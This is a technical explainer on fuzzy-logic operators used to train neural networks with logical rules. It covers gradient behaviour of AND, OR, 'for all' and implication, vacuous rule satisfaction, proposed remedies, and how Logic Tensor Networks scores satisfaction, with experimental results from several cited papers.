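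They first took all operators from one family, with S-implications for IF-THEN. The table gives accuracy in recognising digits.

| Family | "same" | "sum9" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Product, with log-product for "for all" | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% (no gradient) |
| Yager, p = 1.5 | 95.2% (no gradient) | 95.2% (no gradient) |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7% | 95.2% (no gradient) |
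| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Nilpotent minimum | 95.2% (no gradient) | 95.2% (no gradient) |

In the runs marked "no gradient", the derivative of the rules was zero throughout training, which lasted up to 70,000 steps. The code evaluated the rules at every step, but the networks learned only from the labelled images, so their accuracy of 95.2% is the baseline. A developer who looked only at the loss function would have wrongly concluded that these networks had learned from the rules.

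The Yager rules did have a gradient, but training with them made the network much worse, with a result of 77.7%. The product family was the only clear success, but the comparison somewhat favours it because its rules had ten times the weight in the loss of the other families' rules. Much of its advantage also comes from the log-product, which substantially improved the other families when they used it.

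They then mixed families, changing one kind of operator at a time and fixing the rest to choices that had worked well in early trials. The same operators performed very differently in different positions:

| Operator | As "for all", on "same" | As AND and OR, on "sum9" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 86.6% | 20.4% |
| Product (log-product for "for all") | 96.3% | 20.3% |
| Łukasiewicz | 78.2% | 97.0% |
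| Yager, p = 1.5 | 79.5% | 97.0% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| Yager, p = 20 | 84.0% | 94.9% |
| Nilpotent minimum | 79.8% | 96.9% |

Łukasiewicz was the worst choice for "for all" but tied for best for AND and OR. The number of inputs explains much of this difference. An AND of two inputs has a gradient half the time, while a "for all" over a large batch almost never does. When the Łukasiewicz "for all" does have a gradient, the derivative is 1 for every instance, so training alternates between no correction and a very large one.

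The drop to 20% accuracy with Gödel and product connectives is harder to explain. With these connectives, 46% to 47% of the gradient went to the THEN parts of the rules, compared with about 30% for the best operators. But with Yager at p = 20 the share was 66%, and accuracy still reached 94.9%, so the larger share can't be the whole explanation. The rules clearly shaped these networks, and most of the resulting digit labels were wrong.

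The highest digit-recognition accuracy, 98.0%, came from a mixed system trained on both sets of rules. It used the log-product for "for all", a generalized mean for "there exists", Yager operators for AND and OR, and a modified product implication. Such a mixture no longer obeys the usual logical laws. Suppose there are only two objects, with 0.7 for "object 1 is red" and 0.6 for "object 2 is red". With p = 1.5, the Yager OR gives "object 1 or object 2 is red" the value 1, while the generalized mean gives "some object is red" the value 0.65, although the two statements are equivalent in classical logic when there are only two objects. A reader therefore can't use ordinary logic to work out what the system's formulas imply about each other.

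A more recent comparison, Takemura and Inoue's *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), gives yet another ranking. It used MNIST Addition, where a network sees two digits but learns only from their sum. A conjunction represents each pair of digits, and a disjunction joins the pairs that have the same sum. With 10,000 training examples, the network's accuracy on individual digits, averaged over ten runs, was 91.7% using product operators, 87.5% using Łukasiewicz and 82.9% using Gödel. Takemura and Inoue attribute the Gödel result to the operators' sparse gradients.

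They also computed the product in logarithmic form and converted the result back, which is mathematically the same function. This version scored 90.5%, a difference of 1.2 points. That difference is a useful measure of how far scores can move for reasons unrelated to logic, and the deficits of the Łukasiewicz and Gödel families are much larger.

The product connectives did best on MNIST Addition and worst on "sum9", although both tasks involve summing handwritten digits. In MNIST Addition every example comes with the correct sum, and the conjunctions are short, so Takemura and Inoue suggest that the product's inputs rarely get close enough to zero to weaken the gradient. In "sum9" most of the images have no label, and the network can satisfy an IF-THEN rule by changing either side. No family is best for AND and OR in general, so a formula that trained one network well may not train another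 well.

### Getting stuck, and adding noise

Gradient descent can fail to make a formula true. Van Krieken and colleagues tried small formulas from random starting values. With Łukasiewicz operators, "(a AND b) OR (c AND NOT a)" reached full truth from about 83.5% of the starts. The failures match the region where the gradient is zero. When a + b is below 1 and c is below a, both conjunctions are 0 and gradient descent can't change the values. Exactly one sixth of all starting points lie in this region.

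Gödel operators always solved that formula, but they brought "(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)" to full truth from only 88.8% of the starts. Take a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first half has the value 0.4 and the second 0.6, so min sends the gradient to the first half, and training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second half becomes the smaller one and training lowers a again, so a moves back and forth around 0.5. Raising b or c would solve the problem, but neither ever gets a gradient.

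Daniele and van Krieken proved in 2025 that this behaviour is general. Gradient ascent on a Gödel formula acts like a classic search procedure for logic puzzles. It finds an unsatisfied part of the formula, selects one variable in it, and pushes that variable towards the opposite truth value. Such searches often get caught in cycles. If the formula is already true after rounding, the gradient only strengthens the current assignment.

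The Gödel Trick adds fresh random noise to every atom at each training step to keep training from getting stuck. For example, "(A OR B) AND NOT B" is true only if A is true and B is false. If both start out false and B is closer to the cut-off, plain training keeps pushing B up and down across the cut-off and never changes A. With noise, A is sometimes higher than B, so it receives the gradient and rises.

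On random logic puzzles from SATLIB, a standard collection of test problems, plain Gödel training succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, product training in 2.9%, and the Gödel Trick with uniformly distributed noise in 74.5%. In preliminary tests on the easiest set, Łukasiewicz training solved none. On some hard industrial problems, every version failed. On a visual task, judging whether a Sudoku board made of handwritten digits is valid, noise barely changed the accuracy (63.0% compared with 61.2%) but cut training time from 20.5 minutes to 8.5. The time fell partly because the noisy version could use a method that needed less computation to ensure that each cell contains exactly one digit.

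The threshold reading of Gödel logic still holds when noise is added, because rounding matches Boolean logic exactly for each noisy draw. Noise also gives the atoms a clearer meaning. If it comes from a logistic distribution, the share of draws in which a formula is true equals the probability the formula would have if the atoms were independent and each were true with probability equal to its sigmoid output. Independence is a strong assumption, and Daniele and van Krieken warn that it can drive a network to a single confident answer when the evidence allows several. Even with noise, the search can get stuck or satisfy the rules with concepts that do not match their names.

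### No AND has every desirable property

When min is used for conjunction, improving one part often leaves the value of the whole unchanged. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They wanted to use the value of a formula as a reward for robots learning tasks stated in STL, a logic for signals that change over time. If a robot must reach two regions and improves its approach to only one, a reward based on min may not rise.

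An AND has the shadow-lifting property if raising the truth value of any one conjunct always raises that of the conjunction. Varnai and Dimarogonas require this only when all the conjuncts have the same nonzero value, while Flinkow and colleagues require it for all values except the extremes. Product has the property, but Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager do not. Affeldt and colleagues point out that Boolean AND lacks it too, because making one conjunct true changes nothing if another is false, so the requirement comes from training rather than logic.

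Shadow-lifting also conflicts with two laws that Boolean AND obeys, idempotence (a AND a equals a) and associativity (grouping does not matter). No operation can have all three properties. The conjunctions "1 AND 1 AND 1.1" and "1 AND 1.1 AND 1.1" show why, on a scale where any positive number means true. Associativity lets us group the equal values and idempotence lets us merge them, so both conjunctions equal "1 AND 1.1". But the second comes from the first by raising one conjunct from 1 to 1.1, so shadow-lifting requires it to be higher.

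The weaker version of shadow-lifting leads to the same conflict if the operation is smooth where its inputs are equal. Idempotence then gives each of three equal conjuncts a derivative of 1/3. If we start from three 1s, raising one by a small ε gives about 1 + ε/3, and raising two gives about 1 + 2ε/3. Grouping and merging would again make these two results equal.

Every designer must therefore give up some property, and the choice determines how a reader can misunderstand the label AND. Gödel conjunction lacks shadow-lifting, so a conjunct can appear in the formula without influencing training. Product conjunction lacks idempotence, so a rule that appears twice in the loss has a different value than if it appeared once. Quantitative Linear Logic also lacks idempotence.

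Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity. Their operator, the smooth AND for STL described earlier, is idempotent and shadow-lifting. Together with their other requirements, which include smoothness and independence of scale, these properties imply that raising one conjunct can lower the conjunction. With the setting from their experiments, if the first conjunct is −1, raising the second from −0.5 (false) to 1 (true) lowers the conjunction from −0.93 to −1.00.

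In a simulated test, a robot had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each condition. When both operators succeeded, the new one met the task 20% to 25% faster than min. With even a weak initial hint about the right route, both led to a workable solution in every run. Without a hint, min did so in 84% of runs and the new operator in 60%, because the extra gradient often led the robot to a route it could not physically complete in time.

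## Implication and rules satisfied by a false condition

Most of the background knowledge that developers write down has an IF-THEN form, like the rule about chair parts. Training can raise the value of an AND only by raising the values of its parts, but it can raise the value of an IF-THEN rule by raising the THEN part or lowering the IF part. Suppose a car's network assigns 0.3 to "a pedestrian is on the crossing" and 0.1 to "stop". Under the product S-implication, the rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop" has the value 0.73. Lowering the pedestrian value raises the rule's value three times as fast as raising the "stop" value does, because the derivatives are 0.9 and 0.3 in magnitude. If training continues in this direction, the network will satisfy the rule by never detecting a pedestrian.

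An IF-THEN rule is vacuously satisfied when its IF part is made false, because the Boolean truth table counts every rule with a false condition as true. For example, a self-driving car's network can satisfy the rule "IF a person is ahead, THEN stop" by outputting that no person is ahead. A label saying that the network satisfies the rule would be correct, but a supervisor who relied on it would expect the car to stop for people.

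### Four corrections for a raven that is not black

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, explain the choice with the rule "all ravens are black". Suppose a network reports that an object is a raven and is not black. There are four possible responses:

- Trust "raven" and conclude that the object is black. Logicians call this inference modus ponens.
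- Trust "not black" and conclude that the object is not a raven. This is modus tollens.
- Distrust both reports and conclude that the object is black but not a raven.
- Accept both reports and treat the object as an exception, such as a white raven.

Distrusting both outputs is rarely useful, and the network's outputs alone cannot show which objects are real exceptions, so the practical choice is between raising "black" and lowering "raven". Most things are neither ravens nor black, so when a network classifies an object as a non-black raven, it has probably misclassified something else as a raven. Lowering "raven" is therefore usually the right correction for a single object. But if training only ever makes this correction, the rule provides no new examples of black things.

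The same imbalance appears in Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to be evidence that ravens are black. Fuzzy training has a similar problem, because the rule gets exactly the same value whether a network classifies its inputs as a thousand black ravens and one white raven or as a thousand green apples and one white raven.

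van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning using Differentiable Reasoning*, first described the effect on training. They used product operators and found that updates lowering the IF part often strongly dominated updates raising the THEN part.

### Where each implication sends the gradient

The table gives the derivatives of the five common implications. The truth value of every implication falls as *a* rises, so the middle column shows how fast the rule's truth value rises as *a* is lowered.

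| Implication | Gain from raising c | Gain from lowering a | Where both are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 1 if a + c > 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if a + c < 1, otherwise 0 | no region |
| Reichenbach | a | 1 − c | only at a = 0, c = 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | a below c |
| Gödel (R-implication) | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 | a at most c |
| Goguen | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 | c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 | a at most c |

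Kleene-Dienes and Reichenbach both favour raising c when a + c is above 1 and lowering a when it is below 1. Kleene-Dienes puts the whole gradient on the favoured part, while Reichenbach splits it between a and c. For rare concepts, a and c are usually both near 0, so both implications mostly lower a, the truth value of the IF part.

Łukasiewicz changes both parts equally, which treats both values as equally doubtful. The Gödel R-implication never lowers the IF part. Goguen always raises the THEN part more than it lowers the IF part, by a factor of a/c, where a and c are the truth values of the IF and THEN parts. Its gradient also grows as the IF part becomes less likely. If "raven" is 0.1 and "black" is 0, the derivative for "black" is 10, although the network is fairly sure that the object is not a raven.

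All R-implications, including Łukasiewicz, have zero gradient when the condition's truth value a is below the conclusion's truth value c, because the rule already counts as fully true. This covers half of all input pairs. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network assigns 0.499 to "raven" and 0.5 to "black". The network is almost completely unsure about both, but the rule provides no further training signal.

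These differences can lead to very different conclusions about the same object. Suppose "raven" starts at 0.6 and "black" at 0.5, and gradient descent changes both values directly until the rule is fully true. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that with Reichenbach the values can end near 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". This follows from the derivatives. Training lowers a, the value of "raven", at the rate 1 − c and raises c, the value of "black", at the rate a, which keeps a² − (1 − c)² constant. Here the constant is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so when c reaches 1, a is √0.11, or about 0.33. Training raised "black" because the object was probably a raven, but it also lowered "raven" until the object was probably not one.

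The same calculation for the other implications, and for a second object that looks less black, gives these end points:

| Implication | From raven 0.6, black 0.5 | From raven 0.6, black 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | raven 0.6, black 1 | raven 0, black 0.3 |
| Reichenbach | raven 0.33, black 1 | raven 0, black 0.64 |
| Łukasiewicz | raven 0.55, black 0.55 | raven 0.45, black 0.45 |
| Gödel (R-implication) | raven 0.6, black 0.6 | raven 0.6, black 0.6 |
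| Goguen | raven 0.55, black 0.55 | raven 0.47, black 0.47 |

The rule has a value of 1 at all ten end points, but on the threshold reading, the object that started at 0.6 and 0.3 ends as a black raven with Gödel, a black non-raven with Reichenbach, and neither black nor a raven with the other three. In a real network, the truth values depend on shared weights and are also affected by training on labelled examples, so they won't follow these paths exactly.

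### The sigmoidal implication

When a and c are both 0, the Reichenbach implication is already fully true, but the derivative for lowering a is 1, its highest possible value. If the concepts are rare, most objects have a and c near 0, so these objects can supply most of the gradient although they need no correction.

Van Krieken and colleagues designed the sigmoidal implication to reduce this effect. It passes the value I of an existing implication through an S-shaped curve and rescales the result so that 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1:

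((1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (I − 1/2)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The setting s controls how steep the curve is in the middle. At s = 9, the recommended value, the slope is about 2.3 where I is 1/2 and only 0.1 where I is 0 or 1. When a and c are both 0, applying the curve to Reichenbach reduces the size of its derivative with respect to a from 1 to 0.1. When a is 0.5 and c is 0, it increases the size of that derivative from 1 to 2.3. Training therefore concentrates on instances for which the network's predictions are uncertain.

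For each object, the sigmoid curve multiplies the derivatives for the IF and THEN parts by the same factor. If the IF part's derivative is three times the size of the THEN part's under the Reichenbach implication, it is also three times the size under the sigmoidal version. The curve therefore changes how much each object counts, but not the balance between lowering its IF part and raising its THEN part.

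### How often the corrections were right

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the implications on the "same" problem, in which rules about pairs of digit images supplement a small set of labels. They withheld the labels for the remaining images, so they could check each update against the correct answers. They measured the share of the gradient that went to THEN parts, how much of that share went to THEN parts that were actually true, and how much of the gradient lowering IF parts went to IF parts that were actually false.

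| Implication | Digit accuracy | Share of gradient to THEN parts | Correct, THEN parts | Correct, IF parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 95.2% | – | – | – |
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach, s = 9 | 96.3% | 14% | 53% | 96% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | under 1% | 87% |
| Gödel (R-implication) | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | – |

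The table omits Łukasiewicz because the paper's text and tables disagree about its figures.

With Gödel and Goguen, the rules made the network worse than training on the labels alone, although every rule was true. Almost all of their gradient went to THEN parts, and at most 5% of it was correct. The log-product "for all" used in these runs makes the problem worse, because it divides each derivative by the value of the rule. If a is 0.02 and c is 0.01 for a pair of images, both parts are probably false, yet the derivative for raising c is 100 with Gödel and Goguen. With Reichenbach it is only 0.02, and the main effect is to lower a, with a derivative of about 1.

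The 98% for IF parts is weak evidence, because two random images are both zeros only about 1% of the time, and a method that lowered IF parts at random would also be right most of the time. Van Krieken and colleagues calculated that a score must exceed 99% before we can be confident that it is better than random guessing. For THEN parts the threshold is 10%, and Reichenbach's 73% is well above it.

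Even so, they concluded that developers should embrace lowering the truth value of the IF part, because much of the useful learning happened that way. Their shorter study of implications included a run whose only rules were of the form "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they are the same". These rules mention digits only in the IF part, so the network can learn from them that an image is not a zero but never that it is one. Accuracy still rose to 95.6%, from 95.0% with labels alone. The gain is small, but it shows that a network can learn from negative examples without satisfying the rules vacuously, provided that labels or other rules keep its concepts tied to their intended meanings.

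The sigmoidal version was also best in the shorter study, at 97.3%, compared with 96.9% for plain Reichenbach. In the larger study, the two tied under Adam, the standard training method, and the sigmoidal version did better only with plain gradient descent.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, compared the implications independently, using rules such as "if an image may show a car, 'truck' must score at least as high as 'dog'". On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the network classified 77.6% of images correctly without rules, 76.8% with Reichenbach, 67.3% with Goguen and 63.5% with Gödel. Meanwhile, the share of cases that satisfied the rules rose from 84.3% to between 91% and 96%, so reporting only rule satisfaction would have hidden the loss of accuracy. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection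 of photographs. The results also depended heavily on the rules' weight in the loss, and a badly chosen weight could make Gödel look better than implications that should outperform it.

### The missing 6

Vacuous satisfaction is easiest to see when a rule is the only source of information about a concept. Takemura and Inoue removed every label for the digit 6 from a handwritten-digit task and instead supplied the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, this image is a 6". Each training example consisted of a labelled image of another digit, an unlabelled 6, and the same 6 rotated by 180 degrees. The training data included labelled nines, so the network could in principle classify the rotated image as a 9 and then use the rule to classify the original as a 6.

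It could also satisfy the rule by never calling the rotated image a 9. To tell these outcomes apart, Takemura and Inoue measured how often each system avoided calling a rotated 6 a 9 and how often it recognised an upright 6. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| System | Overall accuracy | Rotated 6 not called 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 88.4% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
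| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 87.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 96.7% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The network without the rule classified a rotated 6 as a 9 in 67% of cases, so it had already learned most of what it needed to apply the rule. Logic Tensor Networks, which uses fuzzy operators, classified a rotated 6 as a 9 in only 0.4% of cases. It satisfied the rule almost perfectly while recognising few sixes, and its overall accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than the first network's.

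Three systems that do not use fuzzy logic also failed. Semantic Loss and DeepProbLog work with probabilities, and NeurASP uses a solver that searches for discrete solutions. For this rule, switching from fuzzy logic to probability does not remove the problem. If the two outputs are independent, the probability that the rule holds is 1 − a + a·c, which is the Reichenbach formula. Training a probabilistic system to maximise this probability therefore also rewards making the IF part false.

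The matrix method, by contrast, succeeded with fuzzy arithmetic. It writes the rules as matrices and evaluates each condition with a calculation equivalent to the Łukasiewicz AND. Takemura and Inoue attribute this success to truth values close to 0 or 1, which they say let the network satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. This explanation is incomplete, because a confident "not a 9" for the rotated image would also satisfy the rule. They acknowledge that matching each output to a single logical atom, as both their method and NeurASP do, is not enough on its own.

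The matrix method also seems to have partly taken the shortcut. It avoided calling a rotated 6 a 9 in 77.7% of cases, far more often than the network without the rule. This fits the Łukasiewicz derivatives, which lower the IF part and raise the THEN part equally. DeepStochLog learned the 6 with almost no change in how well it recognized rotated images.

DeepStochLog, which describes rules as a grammar with probabilities, may also have had an easier version of the task. Takemura and Inoue's published code for it derives the answer 6 directly from a rotated 9, whereas their DeepProbLog code lists the acceptable outcomes, including every case in which the rotated image is not a 9. How a developer writes the rule may therefore matter as much as which system they choose.

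Takemura and Inoue then reversed the task by hiding the labels for 9 and giving the rule "if the rotated image is a 6, this image is a 9". DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the nines and the matrix method 65.6%. Logic Tensor Networks recognised none, and never labelled a rotated nine as a 6. The successes also transferred poorly to USPS, a different set of handwritten digits, where networks trained without labels for 6 recognised 56.6% of sixes with DeepStochLog and 42.4% with the matrix method.

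### Remedies

No continuous implication can remove the incentive to satisfy a rule by making its condition false. When the THEN part is 0, the truth table requires the rule to be 1 if the IF part is 0 and 0 if the IF part is 1. The rule's value must therefore decrease somewhere as the IF part rises from 0 to 1, and in that range lowering the IF part increases the rule's value. The Gödel R-implication avoids this only by jumping from 1 to c as soon as the IF part, a, exceeds the THEN part, c, and it performed worst on the digit rules. Most proposed remedies therefore change how training uses the rule.

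In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed the original missing-6 task and a method for solving it. They rewrite the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or this image is a 6" and assign a penalty to each half. The penalty for the whole rule is a weighted average of the two. Training adjusts the weights together with the network, so the system can learn which half should hold for a given image.

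In the experiments, the new method recognised 97.7% of sixes and reached 98.8% accuracy overall, while all five rival methods recognised no sixes. The usual measure of success, how often the rule is satisfied, would have hidden this difference, because Semantic Loss scored 97.0% and the new method 98.9%.

Takemura and Inoue tested the same method. It recognised 0.0% of sixes and avoided classifying the rotated image as a 9 in 96.9% of cases. They based their test on Li and colleagues' published code but trained for only five passes through 10,000 examples, and it is unclear whether the training settings explain the difference. There is a mathematical reason to expect fragile results, because Li and colleagues prove that once the weights settle, the penalty for an OR equals the smaller of the penalties for its parts. A network that never classifies the rotated image as a 9 then has no penalty,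 so any protection against this outcome must come from how training proceeds before the weights settle.

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, changed the weight given to each example. They call the tendency to make conditions false "implication bias" and show that it affects the Kleene-Dienes, Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz implications. It also affects the sigmoidal implication, because the sigmoid does not change the direction of the gradient.

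They demonstrated the bias with a small network that predicts the colour and shape of points in four clusters. All blue points are circles and all circles are blue, but the network was given only one direction of this rule, along with labels for shape. It predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training with the Reichenbach implication it no longer predicted blue for any point. Most points were neither blue nor circles, and each added a small gradient that pushed the condition towards false. Together, these gradients outweighed those from the points to which the rule applied.

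Their remedy reduces the influence of examples that already have a low penalty. One version ignores every example whose penalty is below a threshold. Another squares the penalties. This multiplies each example's gradient by twice its original penalty, so an example with a penalty of 0.02 keeps 4% of its gradient.

The gains depended strongly on the task. In one test, photographs from ten classes stood for the digits in addition equations, and each of 100 rules covered one pair of digits. With one labelled photograph per class, accuracy was 19.0% with the ordinary fuzzy loss, 67.9% with Semantic Loss and 85.8% with the new method. In another test, the rules only linked classes to broader groups, such as "a shark is a fish". With one labelled image per class, accuracy was 23.0% without rules, 22.9% with the ordinary fuzzy loss and at best 23.6% with the new method. He and colleagues attribute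 the small gain to the rules, which do not distinguish one kind of fish from another.

Results from van Krieken and colleagues also suggest that shifting the gradient towards THEN parts is not enough to improve accuracy. The generalized mean error with p = 2, one of their versions of "for all", similarly reduces the influence of examples that already satisfy the rule. On the "same" problem, THEN parts received 14% of the gradient with the log-product, which reached 96.3% accuracy, and 46% with the generalized mean error, which reached 96.2%.

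A more direct remedy is to stop the rule from changing its IF part. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while learning to recognise objects in grid-based games. One of its rules says that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there is a wall to its right. Training with an ordinary fuzzy loss could satisfy this rule by making "agent" false in every cell. The system still uses the value of the IF part to calculate the loss, but blocks the gradient from reaching it, so the rule can only change "wall".

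This need not conflict with the earlier advice to embrace lowering the IF part, or with the poor results of the Gödel R-implication, which also never lowers it. Gödel raises the THEN part at full strength whenever a exceeds c, even if both are close to 0. With the gradient blocked, Reichenbach raises the THEN part in proportion to a, so an unlikely condition has little effect. Blocking also adds information that the formula lacks. Every S-implication treats a rule and its contrapositive identically, so the developer has to specify that the agent's position is the evidence and the wall is the conclusion.

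Andreoni and colleagues report that their system recognised concepts much more accurately than both a purely neural system and another system that combines networks with logic. Their system also changed training in several other ways, so this comparison does not show how much blocking contributed. The method also needs another source of information about the IF part. In the games, each recorded sequence of moves came with labels such as whether the agent eventually reached the goal, and other rules constrained where objects could be. Without such information, the network could still fail to detect the agent, and the blocked rule would not correct it.

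## Logic Tensor Networks and what a satisfaction score says

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) is a leading framework for training neural networks with fuzzy rules. It turns facts, labels and rules into formulas and measures how true they are together with a single number between 0 and 1, called satisfaction. A satisfaction of 0.9 rarely means that the network obeys its rules in 90% of cases.

### From names and rules to one number

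Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed the framework in 2016, in the first of two papers called *Logic Tensor Networks*. Their example concerns 14 people, named a to n, in two groups. The system receives facts such as "a smokes" and "a is a friend of b", and rules such as "smoking causes cancer". It then has to infer the missing facts, such as who in the second group has cancer.

Each name becomes a vector, a list of numbers. If the named object comes with data, such as the pixels of an image, that data forms its vector. The 14 people came with no such data, so their vectors were learned during training. Each predicate, meaning a property such as "smokes" or a relation such as "is a friend of", becomes a neural network that takes in vectors and outputs a truth value. For example, the truth value of "a smokes" is the output of the "smokes" network for a's vector.

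A variable x stands for a whole batch of objects, so "x smokes" gives a list of truth values, and "x is a friend of y" gives a table with one entry per pair. Connectives combine these values entry by entry, and quantifiers reduce a list or table to a single number. A final aggregator combines the values of all the formulas into a satisfaction score for the whole knowledge base. Labelled examples are also written as formulas, such as "every picture in this set shows a cat", so the score combines fit to the labels with how well the rules hold. Training raises the score by changing the networks' weights and any vectors without fixed values.

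### The chair example in full

The chair example from van Krieken and colleagues has the same structure. Its objects are two regions of an image, and the rule that parts of a chair are cushions or armrests has one instance for each ordered pair:

| Chair | Part | IF part | THEN part | Value of the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object 1 | object 2 | 0.855 | 0.55 | 0.6153 |
| object 1 | object 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0975 | 0.9992 |
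| object 2 | object 1 | 0.004 | 0.0975 | 0.9964 |
| object 2 | object 2 | 0.0004 | 0.55 | 0.9998 |

Multiplying the four values gives 0.612. The atom "object 2 is a cushion" appears in the first and last rows, so the derivative of this product with respect to the atom has two terms. In the first row, raising the atom raises the instance's value at the rate 0.9 · 0.95 · (1 − 0.1) = 0.7695, and multiplying by the other three values gives 0.7660. The last row adds 0.0002. The total is 0.7662, the largest derivative of the ten atoms.

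The next table gives the largest derivatives. If each atom comes from a separate sigmoid, whose slope at output v is v(1 − v), the last column gives the size of the rule's derivative with respect to the sigmoid's input.

| Atom | Value | Derivative of the rule's truth value | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| object 2 is a cushion | 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.192 |
| object 1 is part of itself | 0.001 | −0.498 | −0.0005 |
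| object 1 is a chair | 0.9 | −0.426 | −0.038 |
| object 2 is an armrest | 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.038 |
| object 2 is part of object 1 | 0.95 | −0.403 | −0.019 |

The second-largest derivative belongs to an atom that is almost completely false, so the sigmoid removes nearly all of that derivative's effect. The sigmoid raises the relative weight of "Cushion" the most because its truth value is close to 0.5.

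Van Krieken and colleagues present these numbers as derivatives of the loss, but they are derivatives of the truth value. The loss is minus the truth value, so its derivatives have the opposite signs. Anyone who took the printed signs literally would conclude that gradient descent lowers the value of "cushion".

A reader could not tell from the final score which correction the network had made. If training raised "object 2 is a cushion" to 1 and changed nothing else, the rule would score 0.9956. If training instead lowered "object 1 is a chair" to 0, the rule would score 0.9962, so failing to recognise the chair would score slightly higher than recognising the cushion.

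### What changed between 2016 and 2020

In the 2016 system, a developer gave each formula a target interval, and the loss measured how far the formula's value lay outside it. The 2020 *Logic Tensor Networks*, whose authors include Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, dropped the intervals and maximises satisfaction directly. Its other main changes each remove a limitation:

| | 2016 | 2020 | Limitation removed |
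|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | one fixed type of network layer | any neural network | raw images needed a separate system to process them first |
| Connectives | Łukasiewicz in the experiment | product, with the Reichenbach implication | zero gradients over large regions |
| Combining instances | harmonic mean | generalized mean error with a setting p | a single instance at 0 forced the result to 0 |
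| "There exists" | a learned function that produces an example | generalized mean over the given objects | formulas had to be rewritten in a special form |
| Range of a rule | all combinations of objects | optional filters and matched pairs | an image could not be paired only with its own label |

The 2020 version also avoids the log-product "for all", whose results are not truth values. The generalized mean error always gives a truth value, so any formula can be used inside another.

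Product operators still have problems at a few extreme points. If both inputs of an AND are exactly 0, both derivatives are 0, and the same happens to an OR whose inputs are both 1. The generalized mean error has a numerical problem instead. As the truth values of all the instances approach 1, one factor in its derivative grows without limit and another shrinks to 0. Their product never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, but a computer that multiplies infinity by 0 gets an invalid number.

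The "stable product" operators keep inputs away from these points. An AND first replaces each input a with (1 − ε)a + ε, with ε very small, so no input is exactly 0. An OR and a "for all" first replace each input with (1 − ε)a, so none is exactly 1. An implication uses the first replacement for its IF part and the second for its THEN part. The new AND is no longer strictly a t-norm, because "a AND 1" comes out slightly above a, and a "for all" can never quite reach 1, but these differences are too small to mislead a reader.

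The setting p matters far more. For "there exists", the 2020 paper recommends starting with p = 1 and raising it to 6 during training, because a high p at the start strengthens whichever option a randomly initialised network favours. In tests on adding two-digit numbers, p = 2 from the start gave poor results. The network trained well with p = 1 throughout, but "there exists" is then a plain average, and the paper acknowledges that its value is not meaningful for reasoning.

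### Why satisfaction is not a share of cases

Suppose a rule has 100 instances, and the network satisfies 90 of them completely and breaks 10 completely. The generalized mean error is then 1 − 0.1^(1/p). The table compares this network with three others:

| Truth values of the 100 instances | Share true after rounding | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 1, 10 at 0 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
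| 99 at 1, 1 at 0 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| all at 0.7 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| all at 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The score equals the share of instances that the network satisfies only when p = 1 and the outputs are completely certain. With p = 6, the network that breaks every instance scores higher than the one that satisfies 90% of them. The 2020 *Logic Tensor Networks* explicitly treats p as part of a formula's meaning. It explains that "for all" means "for some" when p is low and "for most" when p is higher. A developer can set p separately for each rule, so "for all" can mean different things in two rules of the same knowledge base.

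The chair example shows the same dependence. With the network unchanged, the ten outputs that gave 0.612 with the product "for all" give 0.90 with the generalized mean error at p = 1, 0.81 at p = 2 and 0.69 at p = 6.

Accuracy can also be perfect while satisfaction is low. If every positive example scores 0.7 and the cut-off is 1/2, the classifier gets them all right, but "all positive examples are positive" has the value 0.7. On the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, accuracy was close to 100% after about 100 training passes. Satisfaction kept rising for the remaining 400 passes and ended only a little above 0.8.

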